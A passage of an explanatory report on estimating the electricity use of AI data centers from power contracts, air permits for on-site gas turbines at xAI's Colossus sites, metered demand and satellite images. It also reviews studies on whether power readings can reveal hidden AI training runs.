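| Total | 6,200 | 1,080 |

Only 17% of this is new generating capacity, although Talen and Amazon are also exploring upgrades and small reactors. The table leaves out Clinton, Crane and every solar and wind purchase. It shows how much output these buyers have agreed to support, and it can't be meaningfully compared with the facility power of AI sites without knowing which sites receive the electricity.

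Contracts with unnamed buyers can be counted twice. In August 2026 Constellation said it had signed nuclear contracts for about 920 MW in the second quarter, with terms of 15 to 20 years and start dates between 2029 and 2032. It did not name the customers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). Amazon's Calvert Cliffs deal, announced soon afterwards, could be one of these contracts, so adding 920 MW to the table might count up to 690 MW twice.

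### Finding the contracts

Company announcements are usually the first place to look because they often name the buyer and generator and give the length of the contract. They are also promotional. A company may describe a purchase as powering AI when the contract covers all its operations, and it may advertise a number of megawatts that deliveries will not reach for years.

Sellers' securities filings are often more useful than buyers', since a contract that is minor for Amazon can dominate a power producer's finances. Talen tells its investors that the AWS agreement is worth about $18 billion over 17 years, and it corrects the originally announced timetable in its annual report. The public description doesn't say how much power is due each year or how it is divided between the Susquehanna campus and other sites.

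Some investor announcements don't name the buyer. In November 2026 Talen sold 750 MW of capacity for seven years to an unnamed "investment grade counterparty", according to Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement*. Under a capacity contract, the buyer pays a plant to be available, and Talen said it could still profit from selling the energy. The same 750 MW could therefore appear in a capacity agreement with one buyer and an energy agreement with another. The announcement doesn't establish that either buyer would be a data center company.

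FERC's Electric Quarterly Reports cover wholesale power sales by companies FERC regulates. Sellers report the buyer, product, contract dates and delivery point, and the quantities and prices of completed sales. Unlike an announcement made years earlier, rising quantities over several quarters can show that a buyer is taking more electricity. But the delivery point may be a trading hub rather than a building, and a large buyer may resell the power or divide it among many sites.

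The reports leave out retail sales, purely financial contracts and most sales within the Texas grid. Talen supplies Amazon's data centers as a retail supplier, so the reports would not show those sales. If Talen's generating business first sold the power to its retail business, the reports could show that sale, with the retail business as the buyer. Searches should also include energy-trading subsidiaries. Amazon, for example, asked to participate in the Susquehanna case through Amazon Energy LLC, which a search for Amazon Web Services would miss.

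## Permits for on-site power plants and backup generators

A data center that generates all its own electricity needs neither a power-purchase agreement nor a large grid connection. In July 2025 the Memphis utility was supplying about half a megawatt to the site where Elon Musk's company xAI was building its Colossus 2 data center, so the site looked like a small commercial building in the utility's records. A year later the site had more than a gigawatt of gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, and most of the evidence about them came from air regulators, lawsuits and aerial photographs.

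### The records of a site that makes its own power

Companies build their own plants mainly to save time. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. On that estimate, opening a 500 MW campus a year early would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion, enough to cover the cost of renting many turbines.

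On-site power plants and large groups of backup generators normally require an air permit from a state or local agency. The agency has to calculate how much pollution the equipment could emit, so the application lists the number, type and rating of the engines or turbines. It also gives the address and the applicant. Epoch AI finds that applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the facility's owner. Because companies normally have to apply before they build, a permit can reveal a project while the land is still empty. But the permit covers the equipment the applicant is allowed to install and run, which can be more than it builds.

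Gas supply records provide separate evidence. A large plant needs a pipeline connection and usually a contract for a daily quantity of gas, which an analyst can convert to electricity. A turbine with an assumed efficiency of 35% burns about 23,000 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas a day to produce 100 MW around the clock. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to generate more power, can be about 1.5 times as efficient, so the same gas would support about 150 MW. A gas contract is therefore hard to interpret without the air permit, which identifies the type of plant.

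Some states also require siting approval for large power plants. In Ohio, for example, a state board reviews plants of 50 MW or more. Its files cover the site layout and the plant's purpose, and may include the name of the data center the plant will serve. Elsewhere, a city or county may decide siting, and the only public file may be a zoning case.

### Why backup generators are a less reliable guide than they were

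Even a data center that takes all its power from the grid normally needs an air permit, because its emergency generators burn diesel. Operators have often bought enough generators to carry the whole site through an outage, so an analyst could estimate peak demand from the permit. For example, 60 permitted generators of 2.5 MW each total 150 MW. If a tenth are spares, the site's facility power is about 135 MW.

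Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. One likely reason is that a training run can save its progress and resume after an outage, whereas a bank's computers have to keep running. Batteries can also supply some of the backup power. xAI's first Memphis site has 150 MW of Tesla batteries for outages and periods of high demand, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* Batteries emit nothing, so they do not appear in an air permit as generators do.

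Having few diesel generators no longer shows that a site is small. A permit for many is better evidence that a site is large, though it may cover buildings that the owner has postponed. If the site also has gas turbines, the analyst has to find out whether they supply regular power or only backup, because adding their capacity to the diesel generators' could count the same demand twice.

### Colossus 1 and the 35 turbines

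xAI opened Colossus 1 in June 2024 in a former Electrolux factory in South Memphis. Its electricity comes through Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, which buys power from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). According to MLGW, the factory's old substation served the site at first and would be able to deliver 50 MW after an upgrade. xAI wanted another 100 MW, for a total of 150 MW.

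TVA's board must approve any project above 100 MW, and it approved xAI's request for 150 MW in November 2024, according to the Memphis Flyer. xAI agreed to install batteries and show that it could reduce its demand within 30 minutes of a request from TVA, according to LPM (2024). Fortune (2025) reported in January that MLGW still had to build a substation before it could deliver the 150 MW, and that xAI was running temporary generators in the meantime. A request for a second 150 MW was still under review.

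An analyst could have suspected on-site generation from the gas records. A fact sheet from MLGW (2024) lists a gas service agreement with xAI and another for firm use of the utility's gas pipeline, which would be unusual for a site that needed gas only for heating. An update from MLGW (2025) the following May adds that xAI had paid for an eight-inch connection to a 16-inch gas main. Neither description gives the quantity of gas, so they suggest a power plant but don't establish its size.

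xAI applied for an air permit for 15 permanent turbines in early 2025. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit that represents opponents of the project, and its partners published aerial photographs of 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* describes the photographs, taken with the help of the volunteer flying organization SouthWings. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, had claimed in mid-April that only 15 turbines were in use, according to the blog 512 Pixels.

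Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that SELC's thermal images showed more than 30 unpermitted turbines had been operating. Thermal images detect exhaust heat, so they can distinguish a running turbine from an idle one, which an ordinary photograph can't. SELC's images are good evidence against the mayor's claim, at least for the times of the flights, but they can't show how hard each turbine was working or what happened on other days.

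An analyst looking at Colossus 1 in spring 2025 could have chosen from these figures:

| Evidence | MW |
|---|---|
| Old substation, after its upgrade | 50 |
| Grid supply approved by TVA | 150 |
| Total grid supply requested | 300 |
| 15 turbines in the permit application | About 180 |
| 35 turbines in the aerial photographs | 422 |

The figure for 15 turbines assumes that they had the same average capacity as the 35, about 12 MW each, but the permitted models may be larger. None of these figures measures demand. As a rough check, Scientific American puts Colossus 1 at more than 220,000 Nvidia processors in 2026. If all were H100s, the formulas in the first section would give about 415 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.3. The close match with 422 MW is partly a coincidence, because the site may have had fewer chips in spring 2025 and has probably added newer models since. The match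 still suggests that the photographs were a much better guide to the site's scale than the TVA approval.

After SELC threatened to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, the county health department approved the 15 turbines. xAI removed the rest. According to an SELC attorney, similar machines began to appear in Mississippi around the same time.

### Colossus 2 and its power plant in Mississippi

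The grid records for Colossus 2, xAI's new site on Tulane Road in Memphis, began in May 2025, when MLGW said it had discussed supplying the site with up to 1.1 GW (Hardiman, 2025). xAI had not submitted a final request, so MLGW had not started the study that would determine how much power the grid could deliver. In July, MLGW (2025) said it was supplying around 0.5 MW to the address under an ordinary service agreement and was not powering Colossus 2.

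xAI put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of the state line. The power plant's owner is a subsidiary called MZX Tech, so a search of Tennessee permits for xAI would have missed it twice over, by state and by name. A search of Mississippi permits would also have found nothing in 2025. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) wrote to xAI in July that the turbines would be "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, according to DeSoto County News (2026). Under that interpretation, xAI could run each one for up to 12 months without an air permit.

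SELC argued that the exemption for mobile equipment is meant for much smaller machines, such as a diesel engine towed behind a car. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in January 2026 that temporary turbines above federal emissions thresholds may still need permits. Nearly two weeks after the ruling, a drone with a thermal camera recorded the Southaven turbines running, according to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* (2026).

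In January xAI acknowledged 27 turbines. Southern Environmental Law Center's *xAI built an illegal power plant to power its data center* (2026) puts their capacity at up to 495 MW. The NAACP also cited 27 turbines in its April lawsuit against xAI, but the fleet was already growing. MDEQ counted 46 turbines in May, 60 in June and 69 in July, Scientific American reports. Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) cites emails between regulators and xAI's representatives that put the number at 59. The counts probably differ because they were made on different dates while xAI was still adding turbines.

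The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) and the NAACP had a reason to report a high number, but their figure of at least 27 was far below the state's later counts. The regulator's inspections were better evidence than either side's public statements, though some of the results became public only after reporters obtained the correspondence.

Counting turbines also understated the growth in capacity. Between January and July, the number of turbines grew by a factor of 2.6, but their combined capacity grew by a factor of 3.6, from 495 to about 1,775 MW. The 42 turbines that xAI added in 2026 averaged about 30 MW, compared with 18 MW for the first 27. An analyst who counted stacks in a photograph and multiplied by the old average would have estimated 1,265 MW in July, about 500 MW too low.

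### The permanent plant

The state approved an air permit in March 2026 for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven with a total capacity of about 1,200 MW. It lists the plant that xAI intends to keep and leaves out the temporary fleet. By August an analyst could have found the following figures for Colossus 2:

| Evidence | Date | MW |
|---|---|---|
| Supply reported by MLGW | July 2025 | 0.5 |
| 27 turbines acknowledged by xAI | January 2026 | 495 |
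| 41 turbines in the air permit | March 2026 | 1,200 |
| 69 temporary turbines counted by MDEQ | July 2026 | 1,775 |
| Estimate of facility power | August 2026 | About 1,320 |

The last row starts from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which estimates 946 MW of IT power from satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company statements. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this gives about 1,320 MW of facility power. The temporary turbines could produce about a third more than that. Some excess is normal because turbines need maintenance and lose output in hot weather, and xAI was also preparing to expand. The permitted capacity happens to be close to the estimated demand, but possibly none of the 41 permitted turbines was running at the time. MDEQ said at least 27 were under construction in July.

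Together, the permitted and temporary turbines would total 2,975 MW, more than twice the estimated demand. xAI is supposed to retire the temporary fleet as the permanent plant starts up. On July 30, just before the oldest units reached the 12-month limit, the state let 13 of them run until the end of the year because construction was late. The newest units can stay until July 2027. Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, reported the same timetable from the company, which changed its name after SpaceX acquired it.

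### The lawsuits and the grid connection

xAI has argued throughout that the temporary turbines need no permits, and MDEQ maintains that they comply with state rules. The US Justice Department joined the NAACP case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it, describing the data center as a matter of "paramount national security". Judge Debra Brown let the department intervene but refused to dismiss the case, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

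On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The lawsuit can proceed, but the court has not decided whether to order xAI to stop the turbines. If other courts adopt her reasoning, companies will find it harder to run a large fleet of trailer-mounted turbines without a public permit file.

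Opponents had less success against the permanent plant. They appealed its permit in April, arguing that the permit violated the law (Southern Environmental Law Center, *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi*, 2026). The state permit board upheld the permit after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

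TVA connected Colossus 2 to its grid around the end of November 2026. According to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, Musk said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm that figure or how much power was available immediately. Skidmore dates the start of operations to January, so an analyst who relied on the grid connection would have dated it more than ten months too late.

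The grid connection also makes the supply figures harder to interpret. The permanent plant and the grid could together provide about 2.2 GW, while the campus is due to reach 1.7 GW after two more buildings open. xAI may keep the difference as backup, use it for its other data centers nearby, or never receive the full gigawatt from the grid.

### Counting behind-the-meter plants across the country

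A plant that never sends power to the grid may not need to join a grid queue, so the queues do not provide a national total of planned behind-the-meter capacity. Anyone who wants a total has to assemble it from permits, company announcements and satellite images. Totals from commercial trackers such as Cleanview depend on choices that readers can't see from the headline number.

Southaven shows how much those choices can matter. In summer 2026, a count of permitted capacity would have included 1,200 MW for the site, and a count of installed turbines would have included 1,775 MW. Adding the two by mistake would have given 2,975 MW. The same campus could also add about 1 GW to a total of grid requests. The demand of AI data centers therefore can't be calculated by adding a national figure for on-site generation to the grid queues, since many sites use turbines until their grid connection is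 ready and then keep them as backup.

Trackers are likely to find a gigawatt plant that has caused a lawsuit, but they can miss smaller ones in counties that don't put permits online. Even Epoch AI, which searches permit databases and satellite images for AI sites of all kinds, estimated in December 2026 that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Announced plants may also never open, because turbines are in short supply. A total is most useful when its publisher lists every site, separates permitted, installed and announced capacity, and marks temporary equipment.

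### The Texas permit pause

A political decision can also change the number of permits. On September 21, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott directed the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues the state's air permits, to halt all permits that data centers were seeking. The halt was to last until ERCOT finished its audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid.

Abbott's reasons went beyond air quality, so even an applicant whose turbines met every emissions limit would have had to wait. He said data centers must "pay their own way", protect the grid and water supplies, and complete the state's audits, according to BIC Magazine (2026). He also promised to work with legislators to end financial incentives for data centers.

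The permit halt ended before the audit was finished. On November 13 the governor's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the projects' effects on communities, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16, according to the National Law Review. ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests, and some press reports mistook that figure for the number of data center projects whose permits had been on hold.

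Application dates are a better measure of developers' plans than approval dates. During the eight-week halt in Texas, a count of new permits would have made it look as if developers had lost interest in the state. A burst of approvals afterwards could have looked like a boom even if the number of applications had not changed. Still, some developers may have delayed filing until the halt ended.

The separate pause on grid connections exempts sites that generate all their own power, so those projects could move ahead once TCEQ resumed its work, while large grid-connected projects waited. If Texas approves more turbine permits before the grid pause ends, part of the increase may come from developers who would have preferred to use the grid.

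## Metered demand and whether it can identify training

Meters record how much power a site actually uses, while permits and contracts only limit it. Utilities meter every large customer for billing, so they have readings for any AI site that draws power from the grid. An analyst with those readings could look for an unannounced computing site and try to work out whether it is training a model or serving users. Finding the site depends mostly on who can see the readings, and identifying training depends on where the meter is and how often it takes a reading.

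### How the US government searched for cryptocurrency mines

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, has tried a similar search for cryptocurrency mines. A mine is a site full of specialized computers that compete to solve puzzles in exchange for digital coins, and it uses electricity much as an AI data center does. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (EIA, 2024) reports that the agency had found 137 mines by February 2024. It found them through trade publications, news articles, company financial reports, internet searches, and 2022 letters from mining companies to members of Congress, not through meter data.

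EIA could establish the maximum power use of only 101 of the 137 cryptocurrency mines it knew of. These came to 10,275 MW, an average of about 102 MW each. The total leaves out the other 36 mines and any that never appeared in the press. It also measures capacity, and mines often run below capacity. EIA had both a location and a capacity for 52 mines.

EIA converted capacity to energy by assuming that mines run at 80% of their maximum, based on information from a few sites. This gives about 70 TWh a year. The agency also made a separate estimate from a University of Cambridge index of Bitcoin's worldwide electricity use, assuming that 38% of mining took place in the United States. That share was from January 2022, two years before the report. This method gives 25 to 91 TWh, and the index's central estimate for 2023 implies about 46 TWh. The count of individual mines, though incomplete, produced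 a figure about 50% higher than that central estimate.

EIA found signs of cryptocurrency mining in its own power statistics at five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. Their generation rose sharply from 2021, and the plants used a growing share of it on site. But the agency needed press articles and company reports to connect the increase to mining, because any business that moved in next to a power plant could have produced the same pattern in the data.

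In January 2024 EIA received emergency clearance for a mandatory monthly survey of cryptocurrency miners, to run from February to July. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in February, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public comment period. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and EIA then agreed to end it and destroy the responses it had received. The lawsuit was about procedure, so it didn't establish that the government is barred from collecting such data. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of mines as an option for federal action.

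### Official statistics on data centers

Ireland's Central Statistics Office identifies data centers in the network operator's records and adds up their consumption. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023. These data are much better evidence than EIA's count of mines because they measure electricity use directly, but the office does not publish figures for individual sites.

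Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use and other details to a European database, which publishes totals by country and for the EU. The threshold is far below the 75 megawatts at which Texas applies its large-load rules, so it covers many sites that an American grid operator would not track separately.

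Neither set of statistics separates AI from other computing. A jump in Ireland's total could come from a new training cluster or from cloud storage and video streaming. The totals can show that a country uses too little electricity to be running a very large site, or that its data centers have grown faster than announced projects would explain.

### Customers that could be mistaken for an AI site

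A utility can search its records for customers with high, steady demand. The results would include AI data centers, but also ordinary cloud data centers, cryptocurrency mines, aluminum smelters, semiconductor factories, and plants that make chlorine or industrial gases. Smelters are especially easy to confuse with AI sites because they run day and night and use similar amounts of power. Assuming 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, a smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes of aluminum a year uses 3.5 TWh, or an average of 400 MW.

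Two cryptocurrency mines occupy the site of a former smelter in Rockdale, Texas. EIA reports that their operators expected to need up to 500 MW each. An analyst who had only the area's electricity use could easily have mistaken the mines for a reopened smelter. A satellite image or a business registration would reveal the difference much faster than more meter data.

Cryptocurrency mines often shut down when power prices rise or when the grid operator pays customers to cut demand, because electricity is their main operating cost. A Texas program for such customers enlisted up to 1,530 MW. An AI developer has much more expensive chips and loses more by leaving them idle, so repeated shutdowns on hot afternoons suggest a mine rather than an AI site. This clue may become less useful in Texas, where the grid operator, ERCOT, is offering earlier grid access to customers that let it curtail their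 power.

### Why training makes power rise and fall

Training uses power in a rhythm that most of these other customers lack. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes this rhythm using readings from large training jobs. In each training step, every chip first processes its own portion of the data, making predictions and then calculating how the model's parameters should change to improve them. All the chips then combine their results, so that every copy of the model receives the same update, before any of them can start the next step.

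A chip runs close to its maximum rated power while calculating, but its power can fall almost to idle while it exchanges results or waits for a slower chip. Thousands of chips do this nearly in unison, so their ups and downs add together instead of averaging out. Power also dips, less often, when the system saves a copy of the model to protect against hardware failures.

*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. The 28 MW drop is 80% of the chips' power but would be about 30% of the site's, because 50,000 H100s need about 95 MW of facility power under the server and cooling assumptions in the first section. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) also uses a typical drop of about 30% in its model of training power. The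 match is partly chance, because the first estimate counts only the change in chip power, and cooling and the other server parts respond to the cycle differently.

Choukse and colleagues found most of the variation in power demand at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Some grid equipment naturally oscillates at similar rates, and swings in demand at a matching rate can make those oscillations grow. Long transmission lines have natural frequencies below 1 cycle per second, and neighboring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 cycles per second. The shafts of large turbines are vulnerable at about 7 cycles per second and above. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida varied its output by about 200 MW and caused oscillations across the grid. The oscillations stopped only when operators took the plant offline. A large training job could cause swings of tens or hundreds of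 megawatts.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has described simultaneous changes in AI demand as an emerging risk without an adequate monitoring solution, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). Grid operators therefore have their own reasons to install faster meters, even if nobody wants to use them to identify training.

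### Why billing data cannot show the rhythm

A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to record an oscillation properly. Utilities usually compare a customer's planned and actual demand over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and billing data is often hourly. Hundreds of training steps can occur within one interval, and the meter averages them. The effect of averaging on a regular swing is:

Remaining swing = original swing × |sin(πfτ)| / (πfτ)

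Here *f* is the number of cycles per second and τ is the length of the averaging interval in seconds. For a 28 MW swing at 0.9 cycles per second, at most about 11 kW remains in 15-minute readings and less than 3 kW in hourly ones. No analyst could detect that at a 95 MW site, where a slight change in the weather changes the power used for cooling by more. Averaging over one second would completely remove a swing that repeats once a second, because each reading would cover a whole cycle.

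Hourly data is still useful for measuring a site's size and growth and detecting long outages. It may also show a daily pattern at a site that serves users, since people ask fewer questions at night. A flat load fits training better but isn't strong evidence of it, because an operator can fill quiet hours with less urgent inference. A site that mixes training and inference may also have a nearly flat load.

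### Tests of whether power readings can identify training

Several research groups have tested faster readings, partly because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes sensors of this kind to check compliance. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses measurements from inside the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports readings from a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter for an entire facility, and Chaudhary and colleagues simulate readings from substations that supply three data centers.

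| Study | Sensor position | Sample | Readings per second | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 1 | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 930 five-second recordings | 10 million | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Whole facility | Simulated five-minute recordings, 200 of each kind per test | 20 | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
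| Chaudhary and colleagues | Three substations | 800 seconds of simulated demand | 1 | 52% of synchronized periods detected, with 20.8% false alarms |

Accuracy falls as the sensor moves away from the chip, but the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The studies used different kinds of data, and the substation study tried to detect demand rising and falling together at several sites, not training itself. The two best results come from physical hardware, while the facility and substation results come from simulations.

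### Readings at the chip

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier scored 98.2% using nine signals, including memory use, temperature and data transfer, which a utility never sees, so the score doesn't show how well power data alone would work. The classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other activity. If a regulator checked 1,000 chips and 50 were training, those rates would mean flagging about 49 of the 50 and about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of the alarms would be false.

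The classifier also performed worse when Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as something else. Its accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar cases was 43–87%. An operator who controls the software could falsify the chip's measurements, so the method depends on hardware that prevents tampering.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids that problem because it belongs to the inspector and sits outside the chip. They recorded 17 language models during training and inference, plus 25 non-AI activities, and tested their classifier on models it had not seen. The easiest part of training to recognize was the parameter update at the end of a step, when the chip spends more time moving data and its power drops. Disguising training as inference cut its speed by 28–69% in their tests. The most effective disguise updated only a small set of added parameters and ran inference most of the time. The classifier detected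 it in 48–88% of recordings, depending on the model, but adding a rule for detecting the power drop raised this to at least 98%.

These results don't carry over to a building's meter. The probe responds to frequencies above 34 cycles per second, so it is not designed to pick up the roughly once-a-second rhythm that an entire facility would show. It detects much faster changes within each step, which fade as current passes through power supplies and combines with the current for thousands of other chips.

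Both experiments also omit much of the training that developers now do. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of training in which a model learns from existing examples. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so its chips spend much of their time on work that looks like inference. A classifier built without examples of reinforcement learning could mistake long stretches of it for ordinary use.

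### Readings at the building

Kimpson and colleagues had no power measurements from a large training site, because companies keep them private, so they generated their data from Ko and Zhu's model. They had to build their own model of inference. The 96% detection rate is therefore a prediction of how a meter would perform if both models are realistic.

Even an honest training run does not keep perfect time. An overheated chip or a congested network link can slow every step for minutes or hours, which shifts the frequency of the swings. A simple test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly regular runs but only 59% of runs with a small drift. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It divides the recording into 16-second pieces, compares the strength of different frequencies in each piece,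 and searches for the best continuous path:

Score = average signal strength along the path − average penalty for changing frequency

A high score means something at the site follows a persistent, slowly changing cycle. Two readings per second were enough for this method, although a meter that filters out fast changes before recording them would need about 3.4. At one reading per second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second cut the rate to 32%, even when the meter took 20 readings per second.

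Other activities can have a similar cycle. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of inference, repetitive non-AI calculations, and a power-control circuit in Nvidia's A100 chip that oscillates by itself at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording, so a site that isn't training AI would trigger almost three false alarms over the 288 recordings in a day. A practical system has to combine results over time, and the researchers tested one designed to give a false alarm at about one in 1,000 such sites.

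Even with a full day of readings, that system missed 13% of runs that used the best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found, which was to vary the amount of work in each training step at random. This broke up the rhythm without slowing the chips, but the model needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. The model they tested had 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the increase could be quite different at full scale.

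Detecting training is also easier than measuring how much took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing an operator could hide.

### Readings at substations

Grid operators already collect readings from substations about once a second. Chaudhary and colleagues tried to use them to find a training job spread across several campuses, whose demand should rise and fall together. Their method calculates how much of the variation in demand follows a single common pattern. If every pair of *N* sites has the same correlation ρ, the index is:

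Index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The index is one-third for three unrelated sites and 1 for three sites in perfect step. In the simulation, the normal level was about 0.52 because cooling systems at the three sites ran on the same 20-second cycle. Shared weather or electricity prices could similarly raise the index for real data centers that are unrelated.

The reported error rates would make the method hard to use. Of 770 overlapping periods in the test, 102 counted as synchronized. The method detected 52% of these, or about 53, and raised false alarms on 20.8% of the other 668, or about 139, so fewer than three in ten of its alarms were correct.

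In one respect, the test was also fairly easy because the simulated training job completed a step about every three seconds, slow enough for one-second readings to follow. If the job completed a step every second, those readings would miss most of the rhythm. The researchers also counted periods as synchronized when demand at any two sites was strongly correlated, so their result shows how well the method detects correlated demand, not how often training causes it.

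### How protecting the grid hides the signal

The power swings that could reveal training cause problems for utilities, so data center operators have started to remove them. Utilities can limit how fast a customer's demand changes and how strongly it oscillates at dangerous frequencies. Choukse and colleagues describe three ways to comply. Software can give chips extra calculations whenever their power drops, the chips can enforce a minimum power level, or batteries and similar equipment can absorb the swings.

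Microsoft's software version, Firefly, fills the gaps with unneeded matrix multiplications. This slows training by less than 5% but wastes electricity. NVIDIA's GB200 systems have built-in minimum power levels and limits on how fast power can change. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a software smoother completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power readings. With EasyRider's hardware, the racks' power can drop by 80% almost instantly while the draw from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds.

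An inspector's options depend on how the site smooths its power draw. If a battery absorbs the swings, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the site runs extra calculations instead, moving the meter helps much less, because power is steady at the chips too. A fast probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's might still distinguish useful training from these filler calculations, but they did not include this case in their evasion tests.

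Smoothing that satisfies a utility may not hide training completely, because a sensitive detector may pick up power swings too small to trouble the grid. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, raising a site's power during the communication phase never hid a run from their detector. A graph with no visible pulses could still contain a usable signal, but researchers would need recordings from real smoothed sites to find out. Until then, flat demand is weak evidence that a site is not training, and operators have a legitimate reason to flatten it.

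### Why a site's demand is not the size of a training run

Even with a perfect classifier, an analyst would still have to divide a site's electricity among different jobs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and about $2 billion on inference. Most of the research and development money paid for experiments and other work, not the final training runs of released models.

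As mentioned in the first section, Ostrovsky estimates that final training runs used less than a quarter of research and development computing at three AI companies. That would be less than 18% of all computing under Epoch AI's split for OpenAI. An analyst who attributed all of a company's annual electricity use to final training would overestimate it by a factor of more than five, and by more if the company released several models that year. Spending is only a rough guide to electricity use, because companies pay different prices for different chips. The inference share has probably grown since 2024 as more people use AI.

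A company's average may not apply to a particular site. Developers can reserve one campus for a major training run and serve users from others, and they can change a site's purpose without changing its power contract. A cluster that trains a model in spring may run inference in summer, so classifying one day of power readings would not show how the cluster was used during the rest of the year. Estimating a training run's size requires records that cover the entire run.

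A single training run can also use several sites. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model, released in 2023, across multiple data centers. Adding up a run's total demand requires knowing which campuses it used, and electricity records are unlikely to show this.

Synchronized swings in power demand could link campuses to the same training run if they exchange results after every step. But long distances make frequent exchanges harder, so developers have a reason to let each campus work longer between them. Choukse and colleagues note that methods with less synchronization can reduce a model's accuracy or make training less reliable. If developers overcome those drawbacks, demand at the campuses will no longer rise and fall together, and matching swings can't be used to detect the run.

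## Estimates that combine power records with satellite images

Outsiders rarely see a large customer's meter readings, so most public figures for the power of individual AI sites come from analysts who measure the buildings in satellite images and check the results against permits and company statements. This works because companies usually can't hide the equipment that cools their chips, even if they hide the chips. Epoch AI publishes its estimates and methods, which makes its database easier to examine than commercial ones.

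### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI starts its search with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, it learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Epoch's researchers read that some were in Madison County, looked through satellite images of the area, and found a large patch of cleared land with new buildings. They confirmed the match by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

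Outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to date land clearing and roofing, but too coarse to show individual cooling fans. To count the fans, Epoch AI needs commercial images with pixels covering 30 centimeters or less.

Researchers then look for documents, such as air permits and building filings with expected completion dates, that cover what the images can't show. Power records also help. The grid operator MISO, for instance, reported new large loads in 2024, many of them data centers.

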